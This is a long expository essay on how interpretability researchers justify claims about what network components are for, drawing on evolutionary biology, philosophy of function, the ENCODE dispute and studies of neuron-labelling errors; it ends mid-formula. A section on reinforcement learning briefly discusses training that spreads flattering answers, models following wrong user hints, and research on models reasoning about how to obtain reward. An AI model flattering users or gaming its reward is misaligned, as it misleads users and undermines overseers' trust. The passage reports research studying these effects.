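# Just-so stories in interpretability and how to test claims about what a network's components are for

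## What a just-so story is, and why neural networks invite them

To scientists, a just-so story is an account of what a trait is for that fits the finished trait but that nobody has tested against rival accounts of its origin. The phrase comes from arguments about evolution and has since spread to interpretability, the branch of AI research that looks inside trained neural networks to find out how they produce their outputs. Researchers in that field often report that part of a network is there to do a job, such as keeping track of a sentence's subject or recognising French. They may be right about the job but wrong about why training produced the part. Their usual evidence is that the network performs worse without the part, which shows what the finished network depends on but not why the part exists.

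### Networks and their parts

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a text or an image as a list of numbers and outputs a prediction. A language model's prediction is a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next.

A network does its arithmetic in a series of layers, and researchers pick out parts of several sizes. A neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The result is called the neuron's activation. An attention head is a larger part found in transformers, the design behind most current language models. At each word, the head scores that word and the ones before it, converts the scores into proportions that add up to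 one, and brings in information from those words in those proportions. The activations in a layer can also be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each activation. A feature is a direction in that space that tends to go with some property of the input, such as its being in French. A circuit is several of these parts working together. In this report, a component is any neuron, head, feature or circuit to which someone assigns a role.

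Engineers choose the layout of the layers, but nobody decides what a given neuron or head will do. The weights start out random, and training then adjusts them to lower a single number, the loss, which measures how bad the predictions are. For a language model the loss is usually the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the word that really came next. A probability of 1 costs nothing, a probability of 0.5 costs about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. The method of adjustment is gradient descent. For each weight *w* it computes the slope of the loss *L*, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly, and then moves the weight a small step the other way:

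*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here η sets the step size. Each step changes all the weights at once, and the procedure repeats with fresh data. When each step uses a small random batch of the data, the method is called stochastic gradient descent. Developers can save a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, at any point during training.

Researchers most often use ablation to find out whether a trained network needs a component. They overwrite the component's output with zero or another value, such as its average, and measure how the loss or a particular behaviour changes.

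An interpretability researcher is therefore in roughly the position of a naturalist examining an unfamiliar animal. Both see many parts, some of which look purposeful, but no designer left notes on what each part was for, and they usually can't observe the history that produced them. Biologists have long argued about what one can conclude from such evidence.

### Kipling, bluebirds and spandrels

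Rudyard Kipling's *Just So Stories* (1902) began as bedtime stories for his daughter. In one of them, elephants have trunks because a crocodile once pulled a young elephant by its short nose. In NCSE's *Just-So Stories*, written for the National Center for Science Education, an American group that defends the teaching of evolution, Glenn Branch traces how people later used the title as a criticism. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who used it that way in 1977, often gets credit for being the first, but Branch found Lancelot Hogben using it against Lamarck's theory of evolution in 1918 and Earnest Hooton using it against a proposed human ancestor in 1935. Branch would rather critics dropped the label and just said that a hypothesis lacks evidence, which is good advice because the label, like the stories, is easy to use carelessly.

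Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin made the full charge in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). They accused fellow biologists of splitting an organism into separate traits and then explaining each trait as natural selection's best design for some use. The splitting itself can be wrong. Gould and Lewontin describe the human chin as the product of two growth fields in the jaw, so a biologist who treats it as a single trait will look for the wrong sort of origin. The explanations are wrong more often. If one proposed use fails, the biologist proposes another, assumes that another must exist, or blames ignorance of how the animal lives. For example, biologists once explained the zigzag edges on the shells of clams and brachiopods as braces that strengthened the shell, and later as sieves that kept out large particles. Gould and Lewontin allowed that the newer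 idea might be right, but objected that the failure of one explanation so rarely led anyone to ask whether the trait had a use at all.

Gould and Lewontin's most detailed case is David Barash's 1976 study of mountain bluebirds. Barash placed a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs while the resident males were away. He did this three times at ten-day intervals, once before the eggs were laid and twice after. The first time, the returning males attacked the model and, less fiercely, their own mates. Over the next two trials, aggression towards the model fell steadily and aggression towards the females almost vanished. Barash concluded that males guard against a rival fathering their young while that is still possible. Gould and Lewontin offered the more mundane explanation that by the second trial the males recognised the model as a dummy. Showing a male the model for the first time after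 the eggs were laid would help separate the two explanations, but Barash had not done this. Another group later repeated the work with eastern bluebirds and found no such behaviour in the males. They suggested that replacement mates must be scarcer in that species, which kept both results consistent with theory.

A spandrel, in Gould and Lewontin's sense, is the tapering triangular space between two rounded arches that meet at a right angle beneath a dome. Any dome on rounded arches has these spaces, but the mosaics in the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice fit so well that a visitor could think the spaces exist to hold them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1996), in *One Fan's Pratfalls*, pointed out that the structures are correctly called pendentives and help to carry the dome, so they are a poor model of a part without a purpose. Even so, the spaces do not exist because of the mosaics.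 Gould and Lewontin made the same point with the tiny front legs of *Tyrannosaurus*. The animal may well have used them to get up off the ground, but that would not explain why they shrank.

### The charge reaches neural networks

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, brought this argument to machine learning in *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient. In its opening example, Saphra says that Europeans for centuries thought a cuckoo's egg was an honour to the nesting bird. They saw Christian hospitality in the way the bird fed its guest more eagerly than its own evicted chicks. After Darwin, the nesting bird seemed to have been tricked. Both interpretations fit the same feeding behaviour, so choosing between them requires knowing how the cuckoo came to have its role.

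Saphra argues that interpretability researchers mostly study networks after training, which leaves them little evidence for telling a pleasing story from a useful analysis. The essay gives the example of researchers who found that words close together in a sentence's grammatical structure have similar internal representations in a language model. They took this to show that the model handles sentences hierarchically, as phrases within phrases. But "football" and "match" might have similar representations merely because they so often occur side by side. Evidence from training can support a claim as well as undermine it, and Saphra thinks it supports this one, at least for some models. Early in training, these models encode mostly local information, and they learn longer-range dependencies more easily when these can build on short, familiar phrases.

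The alternatives Saphra wants researchers to consider also come from biology. A component may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, because it mattered early in training but no longer does. It may be a side effect, or it may have been a precondition for something else, as sensitivity to light had to precede the eye. It may also be weak because a competing component took over its function. All of these are plausible for a language model, because it behaves early in training much like a table of short word sequences and only later shows subtler linguistic patterns.

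Saphra had nearly made the same mistake. Colleagues had trained text classifiers repeatedly from different random starting points and found that the results fell into clusters, which generalised to new data in different ways. The tempting explanation was that training runs got stuck in different basins, which are valleys in the loss across all possible weight settings. But one cluster could also have consisted of slower runs on their way to the other, so the team went back to the checkpoints. Models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, which supported the basin explanation, though some other models crossed over to the better cluster.

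Saphra accepts that researchers can establish from the finished network alone that a neuron activates in the presence of some property, or that some piece of information remains accessible inside the model. Even the ancients, the essay notes, could see what many organs were for: eyes see, hearts pump blood "and brains are refrigerators". The last example is a joke about the limits of such inspection, since some ancient writers did believe that the brain cools the blood. Saphra also doesn't think that watching training is enough. Causal claims require interventions, just as research on antibiotic resistance requires deliberately exposing bacteria to antibiotics.

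Ablating a component may not show what it is for. In a 2025 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra gave the example of a researcher who shuts off one neuron, sees the model become bad at French, and concludes that the neuron handles French. But the neuron may interact strongly with much of the rest of the model, so shutting it off would do some damage, though perhaps not for the reason the researcher has in mind. The essay in The Gradient adds that an intervention can put the network into a state unlike any that occurred in training, where it may behave erratically whether or not the component is part of how it normally works. Saphra also distinguishes how a model works from why it works that way, and even a perfectly clean ablation would only address how. The interview also describes neurons in image classifiers that respond to a single class, such as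 cats, which looked essential but turned out not to be.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) repeat the complaint in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, a position paper co-written by Saphra. They argue that most work of this kind still describes which computations a model performs and neglects why they developed. Some safety researchers prioritise immediate fixes and think it impractical to wait for deeper understanding, a concern the paper calls legitimate. For some purposes, those researchers are right. Someone who only wants to switch off a behaviour in one network may never need to know where it came from. But the history matters when a researcher claims that a component exists *because* of what it does, or expects the next network to develop one too.

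### Stories as first hypotheses

Many biologists thought that Gould and Lewontin had overreached. In *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?* (1983), the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr replied that there is nothing wrong with trying a second use when the first one fails, since every science works that way. Researchers who wanted to know how birds find their way home investigated the sun, the stars, magnetism and smell one after another, and nobody accused them of making up stories. Asking what a part is for has also led to important discoveries. William Harvey's question about why veins have valves was a major step towards discovering that blood circulates, and Mayr doubted that anyone would know what the thymus or the pituitary does if physiologists had not kept asking. Dennett argued similarly in *Intentional systems in cognitive ethology* (1983) that the critics had found pitfalls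 in careless reasoning about adaptation but no fundamental objection to the reasoning itself.

Mayr still agreed with much of Gould and Lewontin's criticism. He wrote that the attack on unsupported explanations was fully justified and that biologists underrate chance. But he disagreed with them about which explanations to try first. A biologist can almost never prove that a trait arose by chance but can show that selection would favour it, so Mayr wanted biologists to try every adaptive explanation before calling the trait a by-product. That rule suits evolutionary biology, where researchers cannot rerun history, better than it suits the study of neural networks, where they can retrain a network from a different random start and see whether the component reappears.

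Dennett (1995), in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, argues instead that critics were reacting mainly to laziness, where someone hits on a lovely explanation and never tests it. He compares two stories that he finds equally charming. In the first, a Kenyan bird called the greater honey guide leads Boran honey hunters to wild beehives, and the hunters leave it the wax and larvae. Field researchers found that the hunters took much longer to find hives without the bird, and that 96 percent of the 186 hives in the study were out of the bird's reach without human help. In the second, human ancestors passed through a semi-aquatic phase, which would account for hairlessness, body fat and upright walking. Dennett would love this story to be true and thinks the standard savanna account is no better confirmed, but he refuses to believe either merely because it fits. The honey guide results show that bird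 and hunter both benefit from the arrangement now, which makes an evolved partnership more credible, but they don't show how it began, a limit that Dennett passes over.

The just-so charge applies mainly to accepting a story without testing it. A researcher can reasonably propose that an attention head exists to copy names. The next step is to say what would count against the proposal, and to consider whether the head is instead a leftover or a side effect. Mayr's favourite piece of work shows how a good test can give us some reason to believe a story. Unrelated fleas that live on the same kind of host tend to evolve similar bristles, so consistently that a specialist could look at a newly discovered flea and correctly describe something about its host.

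### Where training is unlike evolution

Saphra grants that gradient descent is not literally evolution, and the differences affect which lessons carry over. Mayr describes evolution as two steps repeated in every generation: chance produces varied individuals, and then some leave more offspring than others. An ordinary training run has no population and no offspring. A single network changes in response to training and keeps the changes, which is closer to Kipling's elephant than to Darwin's finches. The changes are also directed, since gradient descent uses the loss to compute which way to move each weight. Whether this process counts as selection depends on the definition.

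By-products also arise differently in networks than in animals. Mayr stresses that selection acts on whole individuals, so a useless or mildly harmful trait can persist because it belongs to an animal that does well overall. Gradient descent computes a separate slope for every weight, and the slope is zero for a weight that makes no difference to the loss. A trained network can still contain parts that serve no purpose, because a single weight can affect many components, and a step that improves one of them may alter another as a side effect. A weight whose slope is zero may also stay where its random start or an earlier stage of training left it.

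The differences do favour the interpretability researcher in one respect. A biologist has to infer what selection favoured in the distant past, whereas developers choose the loss, can save as many checkpoints as they have room for, and can rerun training with something changed. Outsiders often lack that access. Companies rarely share intermediate checkpoints, Saphra told Quanta Magazine, and it is even rarer to see more than one training run of a large model. Public collections such as Pythia and MultiBERTs, which the essay recommends, partly fill this gap with checkpoints from throughout the training of smaller language models.

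## Stating which kind of function is claimed

Suppose a researcher finds an attention head in a language model that attends to the opening quotation mark whenever the text is inside a quotation. When the researcher ablates the head, the model more often fails to close quotations. The researcher then writes that the function of this head is to close quotations. This wording is typical, and readers can interpret it in at least five ways.

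### Five claims in one sentence

An activity claim is about what makes a component respond, for example that the head attends to the opening mark when a quotation is open and not otherwise. A dependence claim is that removing the component changes the finished network's behaviour. In this case, the model would close fewer quotations without the head. A role claim names the operation the component performs in producing the behaviour. The head might carry forward the information that a quotation is still open, which later layers use to predict the next token.

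Two more kinds of claim are about a component's past. An origin claim is that the component arose in training because it had a stated effect, for example that the head formed because carrying this information lowered the loss. A maintenance claim is that later training kept the component because it had a stated effect, regardless of why the component first arose.

None of these claims entails the next. A component can respond to something without the network depending on the response. In their review *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out that an internal state can carry task-relevant information in a format that other parts could easily read, and still have no effect because nothing reads it. The head might track open quotations perfectly while the later layers get the same information elsewhere.

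Dependence doesn't establish a role either, as with Saphra's French neuron. The head might add a nearly constant amount to its layer's output that everything downstream relies on. Even a real role doesn't establish the head's origin, as with the front legs of *Tyrannosaurus*. The head may have formed because it helped the model match brackets in computer code, and started handling quotations later. A correct origin claim, in turn, may not explain why the head is still there. Another component may now do what the head did, and the head may remain only because nothing removed it.

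The later claims don't imply the earlier ones, either. A leftover component has an origin, but the finished network may not depend on it. A researcher who makes several of these claims therefore has to support each one separately.

### The heart and its noise

Philosophers were working on the same ambiguity well before it came up for networks. Their standard test case is the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. A theory of function has to explain why almost everyone would say that only pumping is the heart's function, even though both effects are regular and both stop if the heart stops.

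Larry Wright proposed in *Functions* (1973) that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Hearts are there because they pump blood, not because they thump, so their function is pumping. This definition is too broad, as Christopher Boorse showed in 1976 with the case of a scientist who notices a break in a hose carrying chlorine gas and passes out before fixing it. The break is still there because it releases gas, and the gas escapes because the break is there, so Wright's conditions make releasing gas the function of the break.

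Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoided such cases by specifying the kind of history that counts. In *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991), Neander defines a part's function as whatever parts of that type did that helped the organism's ancestors or their relatives to reproduce, and so caused natural selection to favour the underlying genes. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), Millikan defines function in terms of copying. Roughly, a thing has the function of producing an effect if it descends by copying from earlier things of its kind and exists partly because they had that effect. The break in the hose has no ancestors, so neither theory gives it a function. Both theories also explain how a part can malfunction. A heart too damaged to pump still has the function of pumping, because its ancestors' hearts pumped. Anyone who says that an attention head is failing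 at its job is assuming some standard of this sort.

A trait's use can change, however, so what it did in distant ancestors may be a poor guide to what it is for today. In *A Modern History Theory of Functions* (1994), Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore proposed that a trait's functions are the effects that explain why natural selection has recently maintained it. By this definition, pumping blood is still a function of the heart, and a feather that first kept an animal warm can now have the function of helping it fly.

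The term "maintenance" can be hard to apply, as two household products show. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, observe that Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its maker started adding colours and moulds for children. They think WD-40 is still only a water displacer, even though many people use it as a lubricant, because the company has not reworked it for that use. If we extended Godfrey-Smith's theory to products, lubricating would probably count as a function of WD-40, since demand for a lubricant helps to explain why the company still makes it. Later training may likewise have reshaped a network component for a new use, or left it unchanged because the new use was already worth having.

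Robert Cummins's *Functional Analysis* (1975) defines function without reference to history. Cummins explains what a whole system can do by what its parts can do. A part has the function of doing φ, relative to an analysis of the system's capacity to do ψ, if the part can do φ and the analysis adequately explains the system's capacity partly by citing that fact. The heart functions as a pump relative to an analysis of how the body circulates oxygen and food. Its noise could also have a function, relative to an analysis of how a clinic detects faulty valves.

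To address trivial analyses, Cummins held that an analysis is worth more when the parts' abilities are simpler than the ability being explained and different in kind from it, and when the parts' organisation is complex. This standard is useful for network papers. Saying "the head closes quotations" explains very little, because it attributes the whole model's ability to one of its parts. Saying "the head carries forward a signal that a quotation is open" explains more, because this simpler ability helps to explain the larger one in combination with other parts.

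Role claims use "function" in Cummins's sense, origin claims in the sense of Wright, Millikan and Neander, and maintenance claims in Godfrey-Smith's sense. Most interpretability work looks for something like Cummins's kind of function. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, describe the field's goal as explaining how a phenomenon arises from organised causal interactions among parts. They add that understanding a part's role requires finding out what it contributes to larger behaviour. A component's activity is not enough to give it a function under any of these theories.

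### ENCODE and the 80 percent

Genome researchers quarreled publicly over this point. In September 2012 the ENCODE Project Consortium, a large collaboration cataloguing the working parts of human DNA, reported in *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome* that it could assign biochemical functions to 80 percent of the genome. Many biologists had thought that most of the genome was "junk", and news reports announced that this idea had been disproved.

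The number depended on a very permissive definition. A stretch of DNA counted as functional if it coded for a defined product, such as a protein, or showed a reproducible biochemical signature, such as a protein binding to it. One such event in one type of cell was enough. These were activity claims. For most of the stretches it counted, the consortium had not shown that removing the stretch would change how a cell behaves.

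In *On the Immortality of Television Sets* (2013), Dan Graur and colleagues attacked the definition. They imagined two identical short sequences in a genome. Natural selection has preserved one because a protein that switches on a gene binds there. The other arose by chance mutation, and the same protein binds to it without affecting the organism. A binding experiment can't distinguish them, but only the first has a function in Neander's sense. Graur and colleagues also estimated that selection protects less than 10 percent of the genome from change. If that figure and the 80 percent were both right, at least 70 percent of the genome would be doing something important that no mutation could disrupt.

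W. Ford Doolittle asked in *Is Junk DNA Bunk?* (2013) what would happen if researchers ran the same survey on other species. Some lungfish have about forty times as much DNA as humans, and some pufferfish have about an eighth as much. If the number of "functional elements" rose with genome size, it would be hard to believe that a lungfish needs so many more than a human. If the number stayed about the same, most of the lungfish's DNA would still look like junk, and it would be odd for the human genome to be the one with almost none.

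Members of the consortium replied in 2014 that biochemical, genetic and evolutionary evidence are each incomplete. Evolutionary comparisons, for example, can overlook elements that only recently became important. That was a fair point, and a map of biochemical activity is a good place to look for candidates. But the original wording had presented a list of candidates as a finding about function. Interpretability researchers can easily make the same mistake when they label thousands of features by the inputs that activate them and then present the labels as what the model's parts are for.

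### Does gradient descent select?

Origin claims need more than a better definition of activity, because the theories behind them were written for natural selection. Taken literally, Neander's definition excludes networks, since they have no ancestors or genes and an ordinary training run has no population.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that training is close enough to natural selection to give rise to functions. They want to show that language models represent the world, and some theories of representation require functions that come from selection. They consider it irrelevant that gradient descent, unlike mutation, is directed, because training and natural selection both give a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. They are probably right about this, since an effect can explain why a trait is present even if the variation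 was directed. A bigger problem, which they don't address, is that gradient descent has no population to select from. They write that weight configurations which reduce error are more likely to persist, but gradient descent never compares two whole configurations and discards the worse one.

Justin Garson's broader theory may help. *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (2017) defines a trait's function as the activity that contributed to its differential reproduction or differential retention within a population. Garson included retention to cover things that compete without reproducing, such as the connections between neurons in a developing brain, only some of which survive. Hard rocks on a beach also outlast soft ones, but Garson argues that this doesn't give their hardness a function, because one rock's survival doesn't affect another's chances and so the rocks are not a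 population in the relevant sense.

Components within a network sometimes pass that test. When one head begins to correct a certain error, less of the error remains, so the slopes pushing other heads to correct it usually shrink. Saphra had this kind of competition in mind when suggesting that a component may be weak because another took over its function. Retention fits less well, because the losing head stays in the network and may learn to do something else. Garson's theory could therefore support an origin claim when checkpoints show that several heads started on the same job and one ended up with it. It doesn't support a general rule that training has selected everything it produces.

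Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, are more cautious than Goldstein and Levinstein. They say it is widely accepted that language models go through something like learning, but less clear that they go through the relevant kind of selection. One could say that models are selected to the extent that other human artefacts are, since engineers make many choices in designing them. On some prominent theories, though, learning can provide functions without any selection. They also distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from the ultimate functions it serves by doing so. For example, training on human ratings that favour truthful answers can give a model the ultimate function of producing true statements.

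Even if that is correct, it establishes what the whole model is for, not what a particular head is for, because the engineers wanted truthful answers and had no view about individual heads. We would have to analyze how the model produces those answers to identify a head's role, and examine what happened in training to explain why the head exists.

The update rule itself offers a more modest way to understand "because". When a training step uses a batch of *n* examples, the change in a weight *w* is

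Δ*w* = −(η/*n*) · (∂*L*₁/∂*w* + ∂*L*₂/∂*w* + … + ∂*L*ₙ/∂*w*)

where *L*₁ is the loss on the first example, and so on. Each term is one example's push on the weight. If most of the pushes that built the quotation head came from errors on closing quotation marks, there is an ordinary causal sense in which the head arose because it reduced those errors. This still leaves room for mistakes. The slope reflects only what a tiny change would do at that moment, so it cannot reward a half-formed head for what the finished head will do later. The pushes may also have come from brackets in the first week of training and quotations in the second.

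An origin claim about a network is therefore best read as the claim that training would not have produced the component if this effect had not lowered the loss. Researchers can test that by retraining, whether or not they call gradient descent a form of selection.

### Reinforcement learning comes closer

Developers often follow the initial training on text with reinforcement learning. The model generates outputs, a scoring procedure gives each a reward, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. This process has competing variants, but they are outputs rather than networks. Grzankowski and colleagues explain that we can think of the learning weight on each possible response as the proportion of a population that gives that response, with reward in place of fitness.

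Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, make the comparison exact. A trait, for them, is any property that can be scored for a prompt and the model's answer to it, such as whether the answer flatters the user. Let *s* be an answer's score and *T* the average score over everything the model might produce. Let ω be an answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Then the change in the average is

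Δ*T* = Cov(ω, *s*) + E[ω · Δ*s*]

This is the Price equation, which George Price introduced in 1970 to describe evolving populations. The covariance is large when the answers that gain probability have high scores. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user, and one training step makes each of those 1.2 times as likely and every other answer 0.8 times as likely. The covariance is 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.1, so the share of flattering answers rises from 50 to 60 percent. The other term covers changes in the scores themselves, and is zero for flattery because an answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.

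A trait can spread this way even if it has no effect on reward. Soubki and colleagues built a toy system with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, in which reward depended only on a hidden quality of the answer. They gave some answers a trait that tended to occur with high quality, and training made the trait more common. When the trait tended to occur with low quality instead, training made it rarer.

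In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober distinguishes selection *of* a trait from selection *for* it. His example is a toy that sorts balls through smaller and smaller holes. The smallest balls happen to be green, so only green balls reach the bottom. This is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small size. The covariance in the Price equation measures selection *of* a trait, whereas an origin claim requires selection *for* it.

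Another experiment by Soubki and colleagues shows how easily the two get mixed up. They trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions with a hint from the user, and rewarded only correct answers. In different runs the hint was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time. When tested on wrong hints, models whose training hints were right at least half the time followed almost all of them, while the others barely responded to them. The Price estimate came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition. Soubki and colleagues treat hint-following as a hitchhiker, because it isn't part of the reward. But with four options, following a hint that is right half the time earns twice as much reward as guessing. For a model that is weak at arithmetic, that looks like selection *for* following hints. The Price equation fits equally well either way, because it is an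 accounting identity.

In their last experiment, they tracked 15 features in the twelfth layer of another small model while training it on arithmetic word problems. They let training change only the layers after the twelfth, so the features' responses to any given text could not change. Even so, features that had been associated with correct answers at the start generally became more active on average, and features associated with wrong answers became less active. This happened because the model was producing different text, which activated the features to different degrees. Someone who saw only the rising activity might well have concluded that reinforcement learning had strengthened those features.

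Reinforcement learning selects among outputs, though the gradient updates that follow can reshape heads. Many of those heads will have formed earlier, when the model was learning to predict text. For them, reinforcement learning is better evidence about why they changed or stayed than about why they arose.

Work on the pressures themselves has only just begun. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when training favours reasoning about how to get reward over behaviour that earns reward without such reasoning, and proposes that more varied training makes the reasoning more likely. This is a good form for an origin claim because it names the pressure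 and predicts the effect of changing it.

### One head, five sentences

The paper on the quotation head could have made any of the claims below. Testing the first three requires only the finished network, but testing the last two requires training runs.

| Claim | What the paper could say | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | The head attends to the opening quotation mark while a quotation is open. | Attention measured on new text, including apostrophes, brackets and quotations that have already closed |
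| Dependence | Without the head, the model closes fewer quotations. | Ablation of this head, compared with ablation of similar heads and with the effect on other behaviours |
| Role | The head carries forward the information that a quotation is open, and later layers use it to predict the closing mark. | Putting the head's output from a text with an open quotation into a text without one, and finding that a closing mark becomes more likely by way of those layers |
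| Origin | The head arose because carrying this information lowered the loss on closing marks. | Retraining from the same start without any reward for predicting closing marks, and finding that the head fails to form although the model otherwise learns normally |
| Maintenance | Later training kept the head because it lowered the loss on closing marks. | Removing that reward after the head has formed, and finding that the head fades while it survives in a copy that continues normal training |

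The maintenance test can fail because a head that has become useless may persist unless something removes it, such as weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. If the head survives in both copies, it didn't need the reward to survive that stretch of training, and the researcher should drop the word "because" from the sentence.

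## Checking that the description reflects what the network learned

Even the activity claim, which looks the safest of the five claims about the quotation head, can be wrong. A researcher names a component after a pattern in the inputs that make it respond, then asks what the component is for. But the pattern may hold only for the inputs the researcher happened to look at, or it may come from the text and not from anything the network learned.

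### Where labels come from

The simplest way to label a neuron is to run a large collection of text through the network, rank the sentences by how strongly they activate the neuron, and read the top ten or so. If they are all about music, the researcher calls it a music neuron. But the top ten can't show whether the next thousand sentences have anything to do with music, and some of those may activate the neuron almost as strongly.

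Nobody can read examples for every neuron in a large model, so in 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons in an older language model, GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, GPT-4 received text that strongly activated it and wrote a short explanation, such as "days of the week". To score the explanation, the researchers had a language model use it to guess the neuron's activation at each token of some text, then correlated the guesses with the real activations. Fewer than 1 percent of the explanations scored 0.8 or higher. Many researchers have since adopted versions of this method. In their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) caution that a high score may partly reflect the guessing model's own skill at spotting patterns.

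### A neuron with three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked at the sentences that most strongly activated neurons in the last layer of BERT, a language model from Google. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from online novels had characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher who used only one of these datasets would have found a convincing label for the neuron.

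To see how common this was, they took 25 neurons and 33 random directions in the same activation space, and collected the ten most strongly activating sentences for each from one of four datasets. They mixed in 29 sets of ten sentences drawn at random. Two people looked for a pattern in each set without knowing whether its sentences were top-activating or random. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets for neurons, 82 percent of the sets for random directions and 14 percent of the random sets.

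The result for random directions is the most worrying, because there is no reason to think training gave those directions a function. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute it to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the sentences farthest out in any direction are often close neighbours that resemble one another. The four datasets also occupy mostly separate regions of the space, so each has a different cluster at its outer edge, and the label describes that cluster rather than the neuron.

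Some patterns held across datasets. The team counted how often each of 915 common tokens appeared as a neuron's activation increased. For about 1.6 percent of neuron-token pairs, the frequency rose steadily in all four datasets or fell steadily in all four, far more than chance would produce. BERT seems to have some directions with a stable meaning, but reading a list of ten sentences is a poor way to find them.

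### High scores for wrong explanations

Written explanations have a similar weakness. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, randomly sampled 300 of GPT-4's best explanations, those scoring at least 0.8. For each one, they wrote sentences containing words that fitted the explanation and checked whether the neuron activated. They also searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and checked whether these fitted the explanation.

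On average, a neuron activated for 64 percent of the words that fitted its explanation (the precision), and 50 percent of the words that activated it fitted the explanation (the recall). The neuron labelled "days of the week", for example, activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Randomly paired explanations and neurons did much worse, so the explanations did contain some information. But GPT-4's scores for these 300 explanations had a correlation of −0.1 with a combined measure of precision and recall, so the scores didn't show which explanations were accurate.

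Huang and colleagues show how a wrong explanation can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The scoring used ten pieces of text, five that strongly activated the neuron and five chosen at random. The mistake can only show up if one of the random pieces contains "2001". If a fraction *p* of all pieces do, the chance of that is

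1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ ≈ 5*p*

If one piece in a thousand contains "2001", the error will go unnoticed about 99.5 percent of the time, even though the explanation is wrong for half of what it covers. Using more random text improves the chance of catching it only slowly. Deliberately writing sentences that contain "2001" works much better.

They also checked whether the labels picked out neurons that affected the output. For example, they ran a prompt asking for Canada's capital, but replaced the values of neurons with location labels with the values those neurons had when the prompt named another country. If those neurons carried the location, the model should have named the other country's capital. On most tasks, replacing the values of neurons chosen by their labels changed the answer about as often as doing so for neurons chosen at random.

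### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by luck. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) similarly proposes running the whole interpretability method on a neural network known to contain no relevant mechanism, to see whether it still produces an explanation. The paper does this with a BERT with random weights. Some patterns in its activations correlated with whether film reviews were positive or negative, and a simple classifier trained on those activations predicted the reviews' sentiment better than chance.

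In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what an image classifier has learned. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a classification. The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output end, and redrew the maps. With some methods the maps broke down, as they should. With others, such as guided backpropagation, the maps still outlined the object in the picture, although the network could no longer recognise anything. An edge detector, which needs no trained network, produces fairly similar pictures.

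The finding that has caused the most trouble for feature labels concerns sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite another network's activations **x** as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

**x** ≈ **b** + *z*₁**d**₁ + *z*₂**d**₂ + … + *z*ₘ**d**ₘ

The directions **d** and the constant **b** are the same for every input, and each *z* gives the strength of one direction for a particular input. Training reduces the error in the sum while keeping most *z*'s at zero. Researchers treat each direction as a feature and label it as they would a neuron.

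Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, fitted sparse autoencoders to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and to copies of those models with random weights. In the main version, the random weights had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. A language model wrote explanations for 100 features from each autoencoder, then used them to judge which marked tokens activated the feature. In the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as features from the trained networks. Features from a control, in which a token received a new random vector every time it appeared, scored near chance.

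The control helps explain the result. Even in a random copy of the network, the word "tasks" enters as the same vector each time, so part of the activations is the same whenever "tasks" appears. The autoencoder finds that part, and the feature labelled "tasks" does activate on "tasks". The label is accurate even though the feature doesn't come from the network's training.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores had missed. For each feature, let *p*ₜ be the share of its total activation that falls on token *t*. The entropy

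*H* = −Σ *p*ₜ log *p*ₜ

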